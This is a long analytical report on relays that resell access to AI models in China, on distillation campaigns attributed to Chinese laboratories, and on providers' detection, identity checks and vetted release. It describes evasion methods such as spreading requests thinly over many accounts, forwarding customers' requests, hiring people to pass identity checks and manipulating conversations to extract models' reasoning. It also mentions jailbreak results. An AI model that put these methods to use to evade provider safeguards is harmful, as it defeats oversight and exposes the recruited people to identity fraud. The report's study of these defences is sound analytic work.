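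Relays can especially distort safety research. Zhang and colleagues tried several jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and scored how harmful the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. With one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the relays' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher using a relay would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it is. A relay can also make a model look less safe, though in the clearest example both scores were very low, at 0.04 through a relay and 0.02 for the official model.

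Checking old results is difficult because services disappear. Four had shut by the time of writing, two of them while the researchers were still taking measurements. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if 30 percent of the papers, or 56, needed redoing, the direct cost would be $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for researchers' time. That is a fairly small sum, and it is harder to work out which papers are affected and to get official access to models that their authors couldn't buy in the first place.

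For new studies, Zhang and colleagues recommend official access wherever possible, including by having co-authors in supported countries run the queries. Researchers who use a relay anyway should name it, test it before and during the study, and keep the raw answers. But some may be reluctant to name a service that breaks the provider's rules.

### Whether poor quality limits the market

Zhang and colleagues compare the relay trade to a market for lemons, the economist George Akerlof's account of used-car sales. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling and average quality falls. Relays that pay for genuine access could lose customers to relays that don't, until few people trust any of them.

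That doesn't seem to have happened so far, probably because many customers don't notice when they get a cheaper model, or don't mind given the relay's prices. Free VPNs also stayed popular after repeated scandals.

Customers who do care have ways to find better sellers. Even for an expensive model such as GPT-6 Astra, Fang and colleagues' test costs about 67 cents once somebody has collected the official answers. Independent testing sites have appeared, but Wu and colleagues found that the ones they reviewed don't publish enough to show how often they are wrong. Some relays display verification badges that customers can't check. Some platforms sell Opus at two prices, which suggests that the market is dividing into cheap, unreliable access and more expensive access that is closer to the official model.

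Poor quality is therefore more likely to change who uses relays than to stop the trade. A company with valuable code has good reason to avoid relays, because a fingerprint test can't show whether a relay is storing its data. A student with a small programming project risks much less. A company collecting Claude's answers for distillation has the strongest reason to test its supplier, since answers from a cheaper model would be of little use. No study has followed relay customers over time to see whether bad answers drive them away.

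## How AI providers detect relays and distillation campaigns

Customers of a relay can't be sure which model they are using. The relay also keeps the provider from knowing for sure who they are. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had traced some of its traffic to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It accused them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million requests, and of training their own models on the answers.

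MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### Linking accounts to one another

A single request from a distiller can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might send. The campaigns stood out because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Detecting this pattern requires a provider to compare many accounts over time, whereas the Great Firewall's 2021 system could judge a connection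 by its first packet.

Anthropic relied on several kinds of evidence, most of which could also have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment methods | One buyer pays for the accounts | A company pays for its staff |
| Coordinated timing | One program divides up the work | A business runs scheduled jobs on several accounts |
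| Repeated prompt structure | The accounts serve one purpose | An app sends the same instructions for every user |
| Request metadata (details that accompany a request) | A particular person or organisation sent it | Somebody copied or faked the details |
| Reports from other companies | The same group is active elsewhere | Both companies misread the same clue |

Clues that are weak separately can be strong together. Suppose that one honest account in 1,000 pays in the same way as a suspicious group, one in 100 sends similar prompts, and one in 50 is busy at the same times. If these traits were independent, the share of honest accounts with all three would be

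1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000,000

If the traits were independent, only about two in ten million honest accounts would match on all three by chance, so a group of several hundred would need another explanation. But people who work for the same company may well share a payment card, use the same prompt templates and keep the same hours, so an honest company with many accounts could also match on all three.

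### From a relay to a laboratory

A provider may know that a group of accounts belongs together without knowing whose requests they carry. The relay with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Lawfare lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the people who use such services. If a laboratory spread 100,000 requests a day evenly across 20,000 accounts, each account would carry only five of them a day, mixed with other customers' requests. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also warns that mixed traffic can make malicious activity difficult to detect.

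When a relay mixes a laboratory's distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic, much of the evidence points to the relay instead of the laboratory. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing, and it suspected load balancing between them. But any relay that spreads ordinary customers over a pool of accounts would produce the same patterns.

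Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek campaign to specific researchers at the company. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff there. For MiniMax, Anthropic checked the timing of the campaign against the company's published product plans. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions but published none of the metadata. Publishing it would have shown the laboratories which details to hide, but without it outsiders can't judge how strong the links are.

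Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that relays often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. The account behind a stolen key has a genuine owner and payment history, and closing it hurts the victim of the theft.

### The September allegations

The September report accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude since February. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about nine times the February total for all three companies. It said Alibaba had used the exchanges to help train its Qwen models. It attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same three months. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was 12.1 million, about 80 times its February figure. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, but publicly naming DeepSeek and Moonshot evidently hadn't stopped them.

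On September 30, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The activity began by early July, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators manipulated conversations with the models, without breaking any encryption or accessing stored conversations.

Anthropic's figures also show how differently the Chinese companies spread their requests. The averages below assume that each company used all its accounts equally.

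| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A limit on daily use might have caught Alibaba's accounts at their peak. It would have missed Moonshot's, because an honest programmer can easily send more than six requests a day. If a provider looks only for heavy use, distillers have a reason to buy more accounts and send fewer requests from each, which raises their costs but makes each account look more normal.

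Moonshot's requests were also hard to spot because real people had written them. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same to some users of coding tools. Requests like these have no template to detect, and most of the accounts that sent Moonshot's appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic allows customers.

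When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing companies were apparently buying from the same suppliers. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before closing any, so that it can close them all together. This should disrupt distillation more than banning accounts one at a time, though the distiller presumably keeps collecting answers while Anthropic investigates.

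### What providers can read

Unlike a censor facing encrypted traffic, an AI provider can read every request, and some of the accused companies' requests apparently revealed a great deal about their plans. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training, Zhipu used it to clean the data it had collected, and Alibaba used it to help build its internal systems. Such requests probably explain how Anthropic can describe what the companies did with Claude's answers, which traffic records alone wouldn't show.

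Anthropic could also read the requests of people who had never chosen to use its services. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of one person for analysis. Requests that DeepSeek forwarded contained working credentials for a Russian government database. Foreign businesses may choose a Chinese model partly to keep their data away from American companies, but these users had no way of knowing that theirs went to one.

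A provider can read all this and still not know which country a request comes from, or whether an account serves one person or fifty. And if a laboratory buys a relay's logs, as Anthropic says SenseTime did through a data vendor, the provider may see no sign of distillation, because the requests came from customers doing ordinary work and the laboratory got the logs without contacting Claude. A classifier that looks for distillation prompts has nothing to detect in that case, so the provider has to find the relay to prevent it.

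Releasing models only to approved partners seems to have worked better. Anthropic hadn't observed any distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. A relay can't hide a few thousand accounts among a small number of partners the way it can among millions of customers.

Stronger safeguards on one model can send distillers to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking capabilities of Claude Fable 5, which has stricter cybersecurity protections than earlier Claude models. It gave up when those protections spoiled the results, and its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's protections therefore worked, but they may have increased attempts to distill a competitor's model.

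### Scanning the internet for relays

Outsiders can look for relays by searching for the servers that the relays' customers connect to. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes such a search by Team Cymru, a company that sells data about internet threats. Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the total later passed 80,000.

A continuing scan finds servers it missed earlier and may also count servers that have since shut down, so the higher total doesn't mean that the number of relays grew more than sevenfold. The scan also depended on recognisable software. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related programs, so Team Cymru may have missed operators who wrote their own. It may also have counted some companies that use the same programs legitimately.

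The Great Firewall usually probes a server after detecting suspicious traffic to it, while a scan can find a relay that nobody has reported. A Tor bridge that uses obfs4 resists both methods because it doesn't respond to clients that lack its secret. A relay operator could also require a secret from customers, but has less reason to because the operator advertises openly.

A list of relay servers helps Anthropic less than it would help a censor, which could block them all. Anthropic has to check whether any of its accounts connect from a listed address. This works only if the relay receives and forwards requests on the same server. Team Cymru saw 17 relays send traffic straight to Anthropic, so the check should catch some, but it would miss relays that forward requests through residential proxies. Of the 26 businesses that sponsor the most common relay program, seven sell them. Team Cymru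 has passed the addresses it found to the AI companies affected.

Blocking whole networks looks unpromising too. The first 10,867 relays were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them. Blocking eight or nine networks removed about 30 percent of Snowflake's proxies. An AI provider also can't treat data centres as suspicious the way Netflix does, because many honest businesses call Claude's API from them.

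Team Cymru also studied traffic to a cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. The average of 13 addresses per relay suggests many small operations, although several people can share an address. The 17 relays that contacted Anthropic directly sent it about 81 gigabytes and received 1.4.

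Team Cymru thought this ratio of 58 to 1 could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the requests or the answers and didn't claim to have found distillation. Ordinary programming could produce a similar ratio, because a coding agent resends the same files and instructions with every request and may get only a few lines back. The 81 gigabytes is less than 1 percent of what customers uploaded to the cluster. If the 17 relays belonged to the cluster, nearly all the traffic either went somewhere other than Anthropic or took a route that Team Cymru couldn't see.

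### Altering answers in secret

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (advisory AA26-251A), which advises American AI companies on how to respond to distillers. It names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.AI). It recommends that providers share more intelligence and monitor accounts more closely, for instance by looking for new ones that reach their maximum usage immediately. It also advises providers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data.

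SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how a provider could have the model reason less deeply, reach a correct answer by a different route, or vary its style. The provider wouldn't tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew about the change would look for a way around it. The agencies want providers to treat safety researchers and outside evaluators differently and inform them of any changes.

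When a provider bans a relay, the relay knows at once that it needs another account, and Alibaba showed how quickly a large customer can switch. If the provider secretly alters its answers instead, a distiller who doesn't notice may go on paying for poor answers and then train a model on them. China did something similar in one respect when it slowed Google before fully blocking it, since some users presumably blamed their connections.

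It isn't clear how long the alterations would go unnoticed, because Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures, according to the advisory. They could compare the answers a suspected account receives with those given to an account the provider still trusts, as Fang and colleagues compare a relay with the official model. An alteration too small for such a test to detect may also be too small to spoil the training data.

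Secretly altered answers are a greater risk to honest customers than mistaken bans. SecureWorld points out that a large business or a benchmarking project can look much like a distillation campaign. A customer who is banned can appeal or go to a competitor, but one who gets shallower answers may never find out, and may release faulty software or publish a wrong result. The provider would also lose the complaints that reveal its mistakes, such as the reports Netflix got from network operators when it blocked innocent households.

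On a relay, the altered answers would also reach the students and programmers who share accounts with the distiller, and many of them would blame the relay. A relay that forwarded every request and answer unchanged could fail a fingerprint test because the provider had altered the answers, so researchers who use such tests would have to rule out that explanation too.

Secrecy is therefore easier to justify when a provider has traced the accounts to a particular laboratory than when it has only seen an unusual number of requests. The advisory's summary applies the advice to "suspected" distillation, but Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes it as covering only requests that a provider is highly confident are malicious, a higher standard that would spare many honest customers.

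### Open defences and their costs

In September, Anthropic listed bans, blocked requests and identity checks among its responses, but did not mention secretly altering answers. It had also made changes that don't depend on suspecting anyone. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version. From Fable 5.1 onwards, new API accounts can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude has already reasoned about. These restrictions can't single out an honest customer by mistake, but they affect every developer who had a good use for the full reasoning or for editing a conversation.

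Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extract.

That is a large reduction, but the campaigns were also very large. A tenth of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would be about 15 million, nearly as many as the February total for three companies. This comparison is rough because the October figure measures text, not exchanges. Anthropic's research found that a model can improve significantly from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A provider can also count only the extraction it detects, so the reduction would look bigger than it was if a distiller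 found a method the provider didn't recognize.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the new classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of cases, and that a customer may have to pay for a request even when a classifier blocks it. If the rate applies to individual requests and the errors are spread evenly, a coding agent that sends 1,000 requests a day could lose up to one a day. Most customers can tolerate that, and they can see when a request is blocked. But when distillers are rare, many of the blocked requests can be innocent even at this low error rate, as with the Great Firewall's tests for proxies.

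### Sharing intelligence between competitors

No single provider can see a whole campaign if the distiller uses several companies' models. *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026) reports that federal agencies accuse Chinese companies of routing millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. An account that looks normal to Anthropic might look suspicious alongside similar accounts at OpenAI and a cloud company.

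A White House memo on distillation had already called for more cooperation in April. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the memo calls for companies and the government to exchange information and coordinate their defences. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. But SecureWorld notes that competing companies have no established system for sharing on the scale the advisory proposes, and the advisory doesn't specify who would organise one or what legal protection participants would have.

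A state can order every internet provider it controls to block the same sites, but AI providers have to cooperate voluntarily, and each may hesitate to tell a rival about its customers. Sharing information also spreads mistakes, as may have happened among streaming services with a faulty list of addresses. If Anthropic wrongly identified a business as a distiller, that business could lose access to several companies' models at once without knowing which company had made the mistake.

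### Evidence from the accusing side

Most of the evidence about distillation comes from companies that compete with the accused, or from those companies' government. Anthropic has also long supported restricting chip exports to China, and its February announcement argued that distillation strengthens the case for doing so. The allegations may still be true, but these interests are a reason to want to see the underlying records.

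The official statements are only partly independent of Anthropic's. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House's April accusation followed earlier ones by OpenAI and Anthropic that year. The April memo, as quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, refers to tens of thousands of proxy accounts, the same order of magnitude as Anthropic's February figures. SecureWorld reports that the September advisory cites industry disclosures about account networks of this size and repeats the story of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but a reader can't tell how much of the advisory is based on it.

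Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but the dates are wrong as written. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model that anybody can download. The advisory also alleges that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus and not Fable.

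The agencies also write that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence of this, and knowing about a campaign is different from directing it.

The accused companies don't appear to have published detailed replies. They might gain little by replying, since a company that denied training on Claude's answers could face questions about why its staff had used Claude at all.

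The evidence about relays is much better than the evidence about what distillation achieves. Relay operators have described their businesses to Chinese reporters, and researchers have bought access from relays and tested it. But outsiders can't tell how much Claude's answers improved a Chinese model, because they would need the developer's training records or a comparison with the same model trained without those answers.

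Outsiders could have checked one of the September allegations without access to any company's records. If Moonshot was sending some customers' requests to Claude, a fingerprint test of Kimi during those ten days might have matched some of its answers to Claude's. The test would have needed many repetitions because Moonshot may have forwarded only a small share of requests. Even a match wouldn't have been conclusive, since a model trained on Claude's answers might resemble Claude anyway. Regular testing of the Chinese companies' services would at least produce evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic.

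## Anthropic's location, ownership and identity checks

If a provider waits until a relay's accounts look suspicious, it will already have served the relay's customers. Anthropic therefore also checks who is opening or using an account, and has added checks as people found ways around the old ones.

### Phone numbers, cards and subsidiaries

Anthropic's oldest checks cover a customer's location, based on their network address, phone number and payment card. They blocked the easiest route, which was to open the website from somewhere like Shanghai and sign up. But a foreign phone number proves only that the user can receive messages sent to it, and people began selling numbers, cards and ready-made accounts to get around the checks.

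The evidence for that trade is strong because sellers advertise in public, but the evidence for some details is much weaker. For example, IANS reports that resellers register Claude accounts with email addresses they acquired in bulk for earlier cryptocurrency ventures, but the claim is third-hand.

A Chinese company with a subsidiary in Singapore didn't need to buy any of this, because the subsidiary could truthfully give a Singapore address. In September 2025, Anthropic said that companies from restricted regions were still using Claude through such subsidiaries, and barred organisations controlled from those regions wherever they operate. The rule includes any entity more than 50 percent owned by companies with headquarters there, whether directly or indirectly, such as through a chain of other companies. Ownership above 50 percent is only one example of control, so a smaller stake could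 also count.

The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, listed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, an executive briefed on the policy expected it to cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and accepted that rivals might win some of that business.

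Companies reportedly responded to the ownership rule by setting up shell companies abroad, and it is hard to tell who is paying for a new company with a local director. Nobody has published a count of these shell companies.

### A passport and a live photograph

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents. The check was meant to tie an account to a particular person, which a phone number or company registration does not do. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical government-issued photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona, a specialist company, handles the images. Anthropic has since extended verification to businesses, which also give a registration number. Its commercial terms require business customers to cooperate when it asks them to confirm their identity.

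Anthropic asks only some people to verify their identity, either when they want certain capabilities or as part of what it calls routine platform integrity checks. Qian mentions that she could still use Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering an identity check.

The Information reported that a co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the week after Anthropic announced the checks. He didn't know whether the checks were the reason. By the weekend he had switched to OpenAI's Codex. This is only one case, but it illustrates a limit on what a single provider can achieve, because users it turns away may switch to a competitor.

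OpenAI bans customers in the same countries, but The Information noted that it did not require identity verification. That was true of ordinary accounts, though since 2025 OpenAI had asked organisations for identification before granting API access to some models. Google also leaves mainland China off the list of places where it offers Gemini, yet all three relays that Zhang and colleagues tested were selling access to Gemini.

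### Ant, ByteDance and a hidden check

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that large Chinese companies were still using Claude. People familiar with the matter said Ant Group, a payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Five employees of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, said it let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, which they used through VPNs.

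The two arrangements got around different checks. Ant's relied on a foreign subsidiary, which the ownership rule had already barred, but Anthropic hadn't fully enforced the rule. ByteDance's engineers held accounts as individuals, so Anthropic had no corporate customer whose ownership it could examine.

Carlini reports in *Anthropic plugs the gaps in access to Claude to stop Beijing* that Anthropic responded by looking more closely at users' time zones and network configurations and acting against relays. Time zones and network configurations can reveal that someone is using a personal account from China, whoever pays for it. Several outlets covered the story, but all relied on the Financial Times, whose sources were unnamed. The five ByteDance employees at least described a scheme they could have used themselves.

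That month, users also learned that Claude Code had contained hidden code that could flag people based in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called it a March experiment to counter account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had replaced it. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude Code. Anthropic's ownership rule had presumably barred most of them already, so the discovery may have stopped some use that the rule had not. But secret checks in a program that runs on developers' own computers also give permitted customers a reason to distrust it.

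Anthropic updated its regional policy again on November 12, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), using Claude from an unsupported region or reselling access without authorisation can now lead to an identity check. Users had begun reporting new requests for identification the day before the update, some on accounts with paid subscriptions going back a year or more.

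### The provider faces the false identities

Tor has to recognise the false identities, called Sybils, that a censor creates. With AI models, those evading the block create the false identities and the developer has to recognise them.

The reversal gives Anthropic an advantage that Tor lacks. Tor can't take back a bridge's address once a censor's agent has seen it, but a relay needs continued access to its account, which Anthropic can close at any time. Anthropic can therefore let in some false users, as long as it finds them before the relay has gained enough from their accounts to justify the effort of getting them.

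Some ideas from trust-based distribution, in which users earn access through a good record or a trusted sponsor, should carry over. Anthropic could give new accounts low limits and raise them slowly, so that a relay couldn't use a fresh account heavily. A relay might let accounts age or buy old ones, but either would add to its costs. Sponsorship could work for companies, since an employer that vouches for its staff has something to lose if one of them resells access. But blame would be shared, as it is with shared bridges, so one dishonest employee could cause thousands of colleagues to lose access.

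Nasr and colleagues found in their simulations that early infiltration of a proxy system was very hard to undo. Anthropic had been opening accounts for years before it asked anyone for a passport, so relays had time to build long, apparently normal account histories. Asking established customers for identification, as Anthropic reportedly did in November, addresses that problem but also inconveniences the customers with the best records.

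The privacy protections in these schemes don't carry over easily to Anthropic's check, which depends on knowing exactly who the user is. rBridge, for example, hides a user's bridges even from the distributor.

### What a replacement account has to earn

Suppose a relay pays c dollars to replace a closed account, including any subscription fee, and earns v dollars a day from the new one after running costs. The account pays for itself only if it survives for more than

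c / v

days. If it costs $20 and earns $5 a day, that is four days.

Identity verification raises c because the relay has to find a person and a document for each account. Detection shortens each account's life. If the provider has the same chance of closing an account each day, the account's average life in days is one divided by that chance, and the relay breaks even when the daily chance equals v/c. The figures below are illustrative.

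| Situation | Cost to replace | Earnings per day | Days to break even | Daily chance of closure at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified account | $20 | $5 | 4 | 25% |
| Verification adds $50 | $70 | $5 | 14 | 7% |
| Same, with twice the earnings | $70 | $10 | 7 | 14% |
| Unverified, lightly used to avoid notice | $20 | $2 | 10 | 10% |

Controls that make accounts more expensive and controls that detect them sooner strengthen each other. An account that earns $5 a day for ten days returns $2.50 per dollar spent if it cost $20, but only 71 cents if it cost $70. If better detection also cuts its life to five days, the return falls to 36 cents.

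A relay can respond by earning more from each account, either by adding customers, though heavier use would make the account easier to detect, or by raising its prices. Suppose the $5 a day comes from selling access at a tenth of the official price, with negligible running costs. To break even on a $70 account that lasts ten days, the relay needs $7 a day, so it must charge 14 percent of the official price. Most customers would probably still pay that. The discount would disappear only if verification became far more expensive or accounts lasted a much shorter time.

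If Anthropic checks only some accounts, a relay asked for identification can abandon the account and buy another unverified one for $20. The check then works like a ban and doesn't raise c. An unverified account that lasts ten days makes a profit of $30, or $3 a day. A verified account costing $70 would have to last 35 days to make the same daily profit. Relays therefore have little reason to buy verified accounts unless these last much longer than unverified ones, or unless Anthropic checks new accounts so quickly that unverified ones don't earn back their $20.

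Passing a check doesn't guarantee that an account will last, either. One user said they passed a check on October 31 and lost the account after a second review on November 12, according to EconoTimes. A relay that had paid $70 for that account and earned $5 a day from it for those twelve days would have lost $10.

*Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* ("Claude's passport control has created a strange business"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found sellers offering accounts in the names of Indonesians for 350 to 2,400 yuan, or roughly $50 to $340. The price depended on the subscription plan, so it isn't clear how much of it paid for the verification. The sellers gave no guarantee against Anthropic closing the account later.

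Verification does least against stolen API keys, since the company that owns the key may already have proved its identity.

### Borrowed faces

An identity check compares a face with a document, so it can't establish who will use the account afterward. Someone who hires a stranger with a genuine passport can pass the check without forging anything.

Qian reports that agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people for this purpose, though she says the claim rests on informal conversations and desk research. She cites a better-documented precedent in Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to prove that each user was a distinct person. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold on a black market for less than $30.

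In November 2026, a story spread about a user of the Chinese social network RedNote who described riding a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra and offering villagers cash to verify Claude accounts in person. Antipov found no independent confirmation that any such deal was completed. *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), an Indonesian blog post by Bhyllabus l'énigme, noted that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed the story. HK01's advertisements are better evidence that somebody is selling accounts in Indonesians' names, but they don't show whether the named people agreed or whether the accounts exist.

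The blog post compares the story to an earlier one, also unconfirmed, about a share-trading app in Indonesia that gave new customers free shares worth 100,000 rupiah (about $6). Recruiters reportedly signed up poor villagers, sold the shares and paid the villagers in rice.

Forgery seems to be a less reliable route. Members of Chinese-language forums complain about the quality of AI-generated documents and warn that the services selling them may be collecting customers' photographs. Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent across many industries in the first half of 2026. It found that 76.5 percent of the attempts did not involve an AI-generated image. These figures cover only the attempts that Persona caught, which would probably not include a hired person with a real passport.

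The people whose faces are used may be harmed long afterwards. Qian warns that a buyer could reuse their images to open fraudulent bank accounts, invent employment records or make deepfakes, and that the person in the photograph would face the legal consequences. That person may have accepted a small payment without knowing what Claude is, and can't change their face as they could a stolen password. This trade can harm people who never wanted access to a restricted service, unlike a leak of a bridge's address to a censor's agent, which harms the bridge's other users.

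### Honest customers with the wrong passport

Anthropic's regional rules are based on where people are, but a passport shows citizenship. In October 2026, Russian citizens living in countries where Claude is available said Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded their passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian on a four-year visa in New Zealand who had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia made similar complaints.

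Anthropic had not commented, and its list of supported regions doesn't mention nationality. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic said that its automated systems had detected many signals of a violation and that staff had reviewed them. His passport may have been only one reason for the ban, or not a reason at all. Some holders of Chinese passports reported losing access, while others reported no trouble. A firm rule against certain nationalities would probably have produced a more consistent pattern, but these accounts come from people who chose to post, so they can't show how often passport holders lose access.

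Anthropic can also ban a user for reasons unrelated to location. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* ("A brief history of Claude bans") describes a Chinese user who at first wrote to Claude only in English to avoid attention. After more than a year, Anthropic closed the account because its systems had classified the user as under 18. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page listed both under-age use and account creation from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban after verification. The current version refers more vaguely to repeated policy violations.

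Customers who pass the check also give up some privacy. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* points out that Persona collects a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on the images or copy them to its own systems, and that Persona may use them only for verification and fraud prevention. Those limits reduce the risk, but the customer still has to trust two companies with a passport to use a chatbot. An honest customer can't share this burden with anyone, while a relay can spread the $50 in the example above over 25 customers at $2 each, none of whom has to show a document.

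Some of the damage comes from poor administration, which Anthropic could fix without weakening the check. Users told EconoTimes that when they were asked for a second document, they couldn't change the type they had selected, and that support pages kept sending them back to where they started. Faster appeals would help wrongly banned users more than they would help relays, which can usually replace an account more easily than they can appeal a ban.

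### Vetted release

Anthropic's strictest control is vetted release, which it used in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. It offered the model to about 40 companies to find and fix flaws in their software. A relay can't register accounts in bulk for such a model, because there is no public sign-up.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a handful of unauthorized users in a private Discord chat gained access to the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it, and had been using it since. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was located online, drawing on an earlier leak about Anthropic's practices. Bloomberg reported that they had not used it for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's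 restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence that the incident affected its own core systems.

Identity verification would not have stopped this, since the contractor was a known person with a legitimate reason to be there. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access. If each of n people independently has a probability p of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is

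1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, a group of 40 would produce a leak about 4 percent of the time and a group of 2,000 about 86 percent of the time. The number of companies on the list therefore matters much less than the number of people behind them.

Lindner went further and said that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group got in. A few people having access is also very different from a market, and there is no report that the group sold access.

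Vetted release is now also a government tool. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI, too, was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Vetted release excludes nearly every honest user, including small software projects that might have used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own code.

### Whether the checks are worth keeping

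Qian argues that each of Anthropic's controls has created a business in evading it. Phone checks created a market for phone numbers, and identity checks are creating one for faces to use in verification. She also thinks the damage reaches beyond China, because someone planning a biological attack could hide their identity with the same services that a programmer in Shanghai uses.

Much of this is persuasive, but a market in false identities doesn't prove that the checks have failed. People buy identities because they can no longer get in without them. If Anthropic dropped its checks, a Chinese laboratory could open accounts directly, without paying a relay or risking that the relay would substitute a cheaper model. Qian's objection is strongest where the checks add little to the price of access but greatly increase the harm to the people recruited.

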